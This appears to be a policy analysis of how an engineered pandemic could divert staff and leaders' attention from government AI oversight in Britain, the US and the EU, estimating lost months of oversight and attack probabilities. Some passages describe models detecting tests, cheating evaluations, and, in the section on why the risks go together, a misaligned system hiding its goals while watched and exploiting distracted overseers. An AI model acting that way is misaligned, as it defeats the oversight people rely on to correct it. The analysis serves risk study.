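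Writing rules depends more on ministers' and legislators' time. Britain wants the G20 group of major economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027, and AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before then (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). AISI's specialists could probably draft standards during a pandemic, as UNESCO's experts did. But leaders would have to agree to the compact themselves, and at a pandemic summit it would compete with vaccines and border closures for their attention.

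In the United States, Congress has yet to grant the missing powers. After the Hugging Face incident, lawmakers proposed one bill that would let federal authorities halt AI models and another that would require independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). If a pandemic struck before the bills passed, the government would face it without either power.

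Enforcement is the task most open to political pressure. When the EU announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. In a pandemic, Europe might need American vaccines or medical supplies, which would give the Commission another reason to avoid a dispute. It could take longer to follow up on the companies' answers without announcing a policy of leniency like the EPA's in 2020.

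### The same few people at the top

Decisions at the top of government are probably the most exposed, because a government can't add more leaders when the workload grows. On 30 November 2026, two days after speaking to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He was also dealing with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and had ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's defences. A prime minister can therefore handle AI and a second problem at once, but the cyberattack was much smaller than a pandemic and was itself related to AI.

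In the United States, too, a handful of people make the decisions about AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) lists the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, among them. Amazon contacted Bessent with its concerns about safety at Anthropic, although he does not directly oversee AI testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave AI duties to the Treasury secretary and the director of the National Security Agency, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Steven Mnuchin, the Treasury secretary in 2020, spent much of that spring negotiating relief packages with Congress. Anyone holding that job in a pandemic would have little time for a warning about an AI model.

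The same problem exists one level down. In September 2026, Jade Leung became both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She had previously been AISI's chief technology officer and the previous prime minister's AI adviser (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Combining roles gets technical advice to ministers quickly, but one person's illness or reassignment could weaken several parts of the system.

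### Where AI and biosecurity staff overlap

The FDA's experience suggests that a pandemic draws staff with relevant skills away from their usual work. Some AI testers have such skills. The New York Times reported that AISI's staff included public health researchers and weapons inspectors, and its work covers biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists biology and chemistry among the areas AISI had tested for two years.

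Britain is bringing the two fields closer together. The October 2026 package included £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100 million will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect and track biological threats, and the rest will fund surveillance and medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply up to £200 million in credits for their models, and Google DeepMind is a partner. One minister, Kanishka Narayan, speaks for both AI safety and the new laboratory.

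The laboratory could reduce staff diversion, because a government with its own pool of specialists in AI and biology would have less need to borrow AISI's. But it could also increase diversion, because it will probably recruit from the same small group of people and would need more of them quickly in an outbreak.

The overlap looks smaller elsewhere. CAISSI recently worked with the company Scale AI to produce DualChem, a test of the risks from AI models in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Chemists would be less useful than virologists in a pandemic. The European AI Office has a unit for AI in health and life science (European Commission's *European AI Office*). But most staff in its safety unit have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", according to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner (quoted in Pisonero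 Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A large cyberattack would therefore draw on the safety unit more than a pandemic would.

Even a small transfer of staff could end one kind of test. Suppose ten of AISI's 100 technical staff are biologists and the health ministry borrows all ten. AISI could then no longer judge in-house whether a model's advice on growing a virus was correct. Its tests for misalignment would suffer less, because they mostly need machine learning experts, who have no special knowledge of viruses. In this area, AISI studies whether systems behave as intended, whether people can control them if they do not, and whether they can evade control.

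Those experts might still be asked to help. In March 2020 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, appealed for modellers from other fields to work on epidemic forecasts, and many volunteered. People who are good with data and large computer systems are useful in most emergencies, so they might leave too, though probably after the biologists.

### What the 2025 shutdown did

The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 after Congress failed to agree on funding. The shutdown interrupted federal AI work without any infection risk, so it is a limited test of how well that work can continue during a disruption.

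*Shutdown plans* (Friedman, 2025) reports that the Commerce Department planned to keep 1,183 of NIST's 3,426 employees (34.5%) at work. Most research at NIST, which houses CAISI, was to stop. *What the government shutdown means for tech* (Axios, 2025) quotes an exception for CAISI, whose activities "funded through means other than annual appropriations may continue". This exception depended on the source of funding rather than the urgency of the testing. The staffing figure covers all of NIST, so it doesn't show how many of CAISI's testers kept working.

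Developers kept releasing models during the government shutdown. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 October and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on the last day of the shutdown, and neither release required CAISI's permission.

Policy work also slowed. Organisers postponed an AI event at which Bessent was due to speak, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). The White House science office said it was still carrying out the president's AI plan, but it had published no contingency plan. Meanwhile, the administration began laying people off. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported between 440 and 600 layoffs across the Commerce Department, fewer than 40 of them at NIST, and sources warned that the department was losing people who knew how to carry out the AI plan. The law that ended the shutdown reversed the layoffs made during it.

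NIST had lost more than 700 jobs since the start of 2025, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The political decision to shrink the agency therefore removed far more people than the shutdown layoffs did.

A pandemic would not stop NIST's funding, and in 2020 Congress gave agencies extra money. The shutdown is therefore little evidence of whether ministers would lose interest in AI or temporarily reassign AI testers, but it does show that the US government was willing to let most of its AI standards work wait. The shutdown also lasted only six weeks, while the FDA's device centre took two and a half years to return to normal.

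### Which protections AI oversight has

Deadlines, dedicated money and continuity plans seem to have helped some oversight survive COVID-19. AI oversight has some dedicated money but few deadlines or continuity plans.

AISI's funding is the best protected, with a yearly budget and what it calls long-term resourcing commitments. A government could still divert the money in an emergency, but it would have to break those commitments. CAISI depends on Congress for funding each year. The administration asked for $28 million for it in the 2027 budget, even though the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%. The AI Office is waiting for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If a pandemic forced the EU to rewrite that budget, the posts could be among the easier things to cut, because nobody would have to be dismissed.

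The AI Office is also understaffed even without a crisis. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes trouble recruiting for an office with well over 100 responsibilities, so replacing specialists would be slow. AISI has a similar problem because it pays most staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

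Most deadlines in AI oversight bind companies rather than regulators. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, for example, promise to send an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission to complete an investigation after it receives the report. The FDA's published targets, by contrast, bound the regulator itself. AI companies also have less reason than drug or device makers to complain about late testing, because they can release their models anyway.

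Publishing its work can put pressure on a regulator to keep going, and the United States now publishes less about its AI oversight. CAISI stopped publishing its research in 2026. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework had not been released. CAISI has also had no permanent leader since its last director resigned, and former officials told the Associated Press that it now reports informally to the White House. This arrangement might bring CAISI more money and influence, but if the White House were busy with a pandemic, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the testing had stopped.

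Continuity planning looks weak too. DSIT's 2026 annual report lists "an absence of tested plans" for major incidents among the department's main risks, as it did the year before. DSIT has also added the risk of failing to deliver its priorities on time. It says its main risks did not, on the whole, materialise. The entry on incidents covers disruption to critical facilities in general, so it does not prove that AISI lacks a plan, but DSIT would still be responsible for AISI while managing any such disruption.

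### Automated monitoring

Software could do some of the work of missing staff. AISI already automates many of its attacks on models, and DSIT says that Inspect, the institute's free testing software, has become an international reference point. In a pandemic, a regulator with few staff could keep running standard tests, or require companies to automatically send it records of what their AI agents do, much as smokestack sensors kept sending data to the EPA.

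AI systems are difficult to test because they can respond to the test itself. AISI studies whether models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. The American centre's NIST website carries research on models that cheat in evaluations of AI agents. A model that finds a shortcut to a good score can look safer or more capable than it is, and a person may have to read through its work to notice. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

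The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI told the prime minister that safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. Both problems apply whether people or software run the methods, but a skilled person may notice a fault that nobody wrote a test for.

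Automated records are also only as reliable as the data companies put into them. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the signatories warn that the most demanding duties under the AI Act depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check these claims itself, including how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in tests. Without such checks, a monitoring system could run without interruption through a pandemic and still rely on incomplete information.

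Monitoring also creates work. Suppose a system checks 10 million actions by AI agents each day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, producing 1,000 false alarms a day. If each took 15 minutes to review, the regulator would need about 31 people working eight-hour days. With only 20 left, 360 alarms a day would go unread, and a real one could be among them. The regulator could use another AI system to sort the alarms, but that system might miss the same things as the first. Even if it picked out the right alarm, an official would still have to order the company to act.

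## How much an engineered pandemic would take from AI oversight

Suppose a group deliberately releases a modified pathogen and causes a pandemic. In the same months, an AI company is about to put a new system in charge of much of its research, and testers have found signs that the system is misaligned. The government has to decide whether to stop the company. This would be a critical moment, when a delayed or missed decision about AI would be hard to reverse. The danger depends on how likely the two events are to coincide and how much the pandemic would reduce oversight.

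### How likely such an attack is

No terrorist group has caused a pandemic, so estimates of the risk rely heavily on judgement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that evidence on catastrophic AI risks in general comes mainly from tests of what AI systems can do and from expert assessments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records on how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

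After o3 had passed the test, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts a similar question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median answer was again 0.3%, which suggests that experts don't now put the risk at 1.5% a year. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Those respondents then learned the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work for eight weeks. Of the novices who could use AI models, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The respondents' median estimate of the risk fell to 0.2%. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence of what current ones can do. Respondents said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a future trial found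 that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that if AI became much better at coaching people through the laboratory work and planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by an individual or very small group's attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% without added safeguards. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. The median estimate from eleven reviewers was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Attacks by governments and larger groups would add to this risk.

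Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites a much higher figure, a 12% chance that AI-enabled weapons and mass harm will produce a catastrophe by 2030, or about 2.5% a year over five years. The figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 AI experts. But the 12% is not an estimate of pandemic risk. The survey grouped weapons with cyberattacks, and its examples of a catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, so a large cyberattack could qualify without making anyone ill.

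The calculations below use a yearly risk of 1%, which is towards the high end of the estimates for epidemics. It is probably too high for an epidemic as disruptive as COVID-19, because an epidemic could kill 100,000 people without dominating politics for years. Righetti's central estimate was 2.5 million deaths if an attack grew into an epidemic, while countries had reported about 6.9 million COVID-19 deaths to the WHO by May 2023.

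Some specialists think policymakers already pay too much attention to the worst cases. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that nightmare scenarios distort policy on unconventional weapons. In *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026), the virologist Jason Kaelber accepts that the danger is real but rejects the idea that it threatens civilisation. But a pandemic could draw attention away from AI oversight without threatening civilisation. COVID-19 was far from such a threat, and it still took up most of the agenda of the US Congress for months.

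Safeguards could also lower the risk. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% in a scenario where AI had made half of non-experts capable of producing a dangerous virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their models harder to trick and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### How it would differ from COVID-19

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise on such an attack in February 2025 with 14 senior leaders and experts. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O’Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the fictional scenario, in which an extremist group uses AI tools to design a virus and releases it in several cities. Thirteen months after doctors detect the outbreak, there have been 857 million cases and 60 million deaths.

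The number of cases is close to the 765 million that countries had reported for COVID-19 by May 2023, but almost nine times as many people die, in about a third of the time. These figures are invented, and an attack could easily be milder. But in an attack as severe as the one described, leaders would find it much harder to keep part of the week free for AI than they did for other subjects in 2020.

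The acute phase might last about as long as it did with COVID-19. In the exercise, vaccination begins a year after the WHO declares an emergency, compared with about eleven months for the first mass campaigns in 2020. But unlike a natural outbreak, a deliberate release could be followed by another. The fictional group had drafted plans for other attacks, and a real government would have to allow for that possibility even after infections fell.

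Illness kept fewer people from work during COVID-19 than governments had feared. British ministers warned in March 2020 that up to a fifth of workers could be absent in the worst weeks. Britain's sickness absence rate for the whole of 2020 was 1.8%, the lowest since records began in 1995, partly because people who stayed at home caught fewer other illnesses. A deadlier disease would probably lead to more absence, since people would also have to care for sick relatives or bereaved children. Working from home protects AI testers from infection, but those who fall ill still can't test models.

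Investigators would also have to find out who was responsible. In the exercise they do so within a month, which may be optimistic. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026) points out that attackers can hide their preparations inside legitimate science and that the effects of a biological weapon can be delayed or ambiguous. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI did not close its case until 2010.

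Investigators of an engineered pandemic may now have more suspects to consider. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, argue that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are giving new actors capabilities that only state programmes used to have. If investigators suspected that the attackers had used an AI model, they would want its developer's records and an expert opinion on how much the model had helped. Government AI testers would be the obvious people to ask for that opinion, so the attack could divert machine learning specialists as well as biologists.

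During COVID-19, armed forces mostly supported civilian agencies, for example by building hospitals and distributing vaccines. After a biological attack, they would also have to help prevent another one and prepare to respond if a foreign state was behind it. The Republic of Agora (2026) published recommendations to give the FBI, the CIA, the Defense Department, the State Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence stronger powers to investigate deliberate outbreaks. COVID-19 demanded less of security officials than of health officials. Some security officials now have AI duties too, so an engineered pandemic would compete with AI for their time more directly than COVID-19 did.

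### The loss in months of oversight

We can add up the losses across oversight tasks as

*L* = Σ *w* × *f* × *m*,

where *w* is a task's share of all oversight work, *f* is the fraction of that task that officials stop doing, and *m* is the number of months this lasts. The result is in months of normal oversight. If every task loses the same fraction for the same time, the shares add up to one and the formula becomes *f* × *m*.

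Nobody has measured how much, or for how long, a pandemic reduces AI oversight, so the numbers here are illustrative. In a mild case, oversight falls by 10% for 6 months, a loss equal to 0.6 months of normal oversight, or about 18 days. In a severe case, it falls by 50% for 12 months, a loss equal to 6 months.

Both figures are based on oversight returning to normal overnight. If it recovers at a steady rate over *r* months, the average loss during the recovery is half of *f*, which adds *f* × *r* ÷ 2 to each figure.

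| Case | Fraction lost | Months at that level | Loss before recovery | Months to recover | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 6 | 0.6 months | 6 | 0.9 months |
| Severe | 50% | 12 | 6 months | 18 | 10.5 months |

The severe case lasts 30 months, about as long as the FDA's device centre needed to return to normal. Its 50% loss of AI oversight is larger than the centre's loss, even though more than half of the centre's staff worked on COVID-19. To lose half of its AI oversight, a government would probably have to neglect it or relax enforcement, as well as borrow some of its staff.

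In practice the loss would be uneven. This table gives a hypothetical case between the two, with the largest losses in the work that depends most on leaders' time.

| Task | Share of work | Fraction lost | Months | Loss in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | 40% | 10% | 6 | 0.24 |
| Investigating incidents | 20% | 25% | 8 | 0.40 |
| Writing rules | 15% | 60% | 10 | 0.90 |
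| Enforcing rules | 20% | 30% | 10 | 0.60 |
| Deciding at the top of government | 5% | 80% | 10 | 0.40 |
| Total | 100% | | | 2.54 |

Testing is the largest task but contributes less than a tenth of the loss. Writing rules contributes more than a third, and much of that work could wait.

The sum has a serious weakness: it treats the tasks as interchangeable, when some depend on each other. To correct a misaligned system, testers have to find the fault, investigators have to confirm it and leaders have to act. Suppose that in a given month testers are 90% as likely as usual to do their part, investigators 75% and leaders 20%. The chance that all three happen falls to 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 13.5% of normal, even though officials are still doing 72% of their usual work. Leaders might catch up later, which would only delay the correction, but at a critical moment they might not get the chance.

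### Six months at the current pace of AI

In the severe case, the government would lose the equivalent of six months of normal oversight, and AI development can change a lot in that time. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, that its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Officials who last looked closely at the company in February would have seen staff leading nearly all of its research, which was no longer true by August.

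The estimate is rough because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, people still supervised the work, and other companies may be ahead or behind. The share can't grow 26-fold again, so a straight-line projection of the trend would be wrong. Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate to slow development.

The mild loss of 18 days would rarely matter at this pace, unless it came at a critical time. The severe loss would leave a significant gap, because Britain's AI Security Institute usually tests about six models in six months. By the time the institute caught up, some of those models might already be helping to build their successors, and a fault in one could then affect the next.

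### The chance of coincidence

If an attack has the same probability *p* every year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a yearly risk of 1% and a critical moment lasting two years, the chance is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

This counts only attacks that begin during the critical moment, but an earlier attack could still be disrupting oversight when that moment begins. If the disruption lasts 30 months, as in the severe case, the disruption from any attack within a four-and-a-half-year period would overlap with the critical moment at least briefly.

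| Yearly risk | Attack begins during the two years | Attack disrupts some part of the two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 1.5% | 3.0% | 6.6% |

The last column applies to a critical moment that is still some years away. If that moment began tomorrow, we would already know that no such pandemic was under way, so the middle column would apply instead.

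A 2% chance of losing 10.5 months is an average loss of about six days. The 2025 US government shutdown lasted much longer, at six weeks, though it stopped only some of the work. On average, then, ordinary political disruptions probably take more time from AI oversight than engineered pandemics do.

Averages are a poor guide if the harm is irreversible. The estimate should then focus on how much a pandemic raises the chance of missing the decision. If a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of occurring and would make a missed decision 20 percentage points more likely, the added risk would be 0.4%, or one in 250. That would be easy to accept if the result were a late report, but not if it were permanent loss of control over an AI system.

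### Why the two risks may go together

The 2% figure assumes that an attack is no more likely during a critical moment than at any other time. Faster AI progress could make both attacks and critical moments more likely.

Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a critical moment arrives in 80% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones. Suppose also that the yearly risk of an attack is 1.5% if progress is fast and 0.3% if it is slow, as in the 2025 survey. Over two years, the chance of an attack is then 3.0% in the fast case and 0.6% in the slow one, an average of 1.8%. Because eight out of nine critical moments occur when progress is fast, the chance during a critical moment is about 2.7%, or 1.5 times the average.

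Forecasters expect the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to rise with AI capabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030 at 0.08% if progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid. In September, the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported forecasts by four leading AI models. Each model's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42 when it was conditioned on capabilities growing faster over the next six months than that model had forecast. Both sets of forecasts cover every way AI might cause such a disaster, so they don't show how closely pandemics and misalignment are linked.

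AI progress could also weaken the link by helping scientists detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. In the exercise, AI tools sped up vaccine development, but 60 million people had died by the time the vaccine was ready. Better defences would make a severe pandemic less likely even if attempts became more common.

A misaligned system could also break the assumption by exploiting the distraction. It might behave well while people were watching closely and act on its real goals once they were busy. It would not need to have caused the pandemic, since any system with access to the news would know about one. In the most extreme case, the system would help start the outbreak that distracted its overseers.

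Human behaviour offers some precedent for this logic, since American coal plants seem to have polluted more while federal inspectors were on leave. But the system would have to judge correctly that oversight had weakened and that the pandemic was not part of a test, and then get past monitoring software that kept running. This possibility is a reason to treat 2% as uncertain, but no available evidence supports a specific higher number.

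### The case that oversight would gain

The calculations so far assume that a pandemic takes attention away from AI. But if investigators traced an engineered pandemic to AI, it could draw attention to AI and open a policy window. During COVID-19, other issues did best when they were closely connected to the emergency, as AI would be in this case.

Lawmakers already have proposals to build on, such as the American bills on halting and auditing AI models. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, without assuming a disaster. Governments can also act against particular models, as the US government did on 12 June 2026 when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

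AI companies might also resist regulation less. Axios asked AI leaders about their greatest private fear, and almost all named a deadly pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop. After such an outbreak, an executive who had feared one for years might accept rules that were once unthinkable.

A deliberate attack may produce preventive laws that a natural outbreak does not. In June 2002, less than a year after the anthrax letters arrived, Congress passed a law that tightened controls on laboratories holding dangerous pathogens. It did so during a war and almost eight years before the FBI closed its case on the letters. Congress's first COVID-19 laws, by contrast, did not try to prevent the next pandemic.

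The gain could cancel the loss. If a government increased its AI oversight by a quarter for two years, it would gain 0.25 × 24, or 6 months of oversight, the same amount it lost in the severe case before counting recovery. To make up the full 10.5 months, the increase would have to last three and a half years.

There are two main reasons to doubt that this would help at a critical moment. The first is that the losses start at once, while the gains must wait for attribution, legislation and recruitment. Six months gained in 2029 would come too late for a decision due in 2027. In the exercise, an international commission on the origins of the virus forms only a year after investigators name the group.

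Lawmakers might also address the wrong problem. The 2002 law dealt with pathogens because pathogens had killed people. After an AI-assisted attack, the natural response would be to make AI models refuse dangerous biological questions, restrict specialised design tools and screen DNA orders. These measures would do little about an AI system that pursued its own goals. A law that let officials inspect any model or stop its release would help with both problems, so the value of this opportunity to legislate depends heavily on which bill is ready.

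Preparation could solve part of the timing problem. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) calls for replacing purely voluntary safeguards with clear triggers for action, agreed before a crisis. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) also wants defences built before AI-enabled weapons become "demonstrably effective". If such triggers also covered AI systems that resist control, officials could act on them without waiting for a busy legislature.

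### If AI development slows too

A pandemic could also give overseers more time by slowing AI companies. Lockdowns might delay data centres and chip production, and AI researchers, like regulators, would fall ill. If oversight falls by a fraction *f* and AI development by a fraction *d*, oversight per unit of development is (1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times its usual level.

In the severe case, *f* is 50%. If development slowed by 20%, this ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 63% of normal, so the effective loss would be 37% instead of 50%. If development also halved, the ratio would stay at its normal level. If development fell by more than half, AI would have more oversight relative to its pace of development than before the pandemic.

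COVID-19 gives little reason to expect a slowdown of that size. OpenAI released GPT-3 in the middle of 2020, and programmers generally found it easy to work from home. Development may now depend even less on healthy staff, because AI does more of the research. A pandemic could even lead managers at the companies to hand over more work to AI while their researchers were ill and fewer people were available to check it.

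A much deadlier pandemic might slow AI as well, because data centres need electricity, spare parts and people to repair them, and new chips come from a few factories with long supply chains. But existing data centres could run for some time after construction stopped. In that case, the slowdown would come after the loss of oversight, and the months in between would be the most dangerous.

### What would favour each view

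The response to smaller AI incidents is some evidence that harm from AI draws officials' attention to it. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 soon prompted an EU inquiry and new American bills, but no pandemic was competing for officials' time. A better test would be an AI incident during another emergency, such as a war or a large natural outbreak. If regulators handled the incident at their usual pace, the losses in the tables above would look too pessimistic.

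In the first few months after an attack, quick and public attribution to an AI model would be evidence that oversight would gain, as would emergency funding for AI testing. The wording of the first bills would be particularly informative. Powers over all advanced models would suggest that the attack had helped the effort against misalignment, while rules that covered only biology would suggest that it had not.

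Staff logs showing AI testers working for the health or defence ministry would be evidence of crowding out. So would unanswered incident reports, missed meetings of the ministers responsible for AI, or requests from companies to skip safety reports. If investigators still didn't know the source of the pandemic after six months, any policy window for AI would probably have opened too late or not at all.

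An observer could check whether AI development had slowed as well by comparing the computing power companies used for training with the number of models governments tested. A drop in releases would not be enough evidence of a slowdown, because a company might keep developing a model for its own use. If training continued at its old pace while government testing fell, the pandemic would be letting developers get ahead of overseers, who might not be able to catch up.
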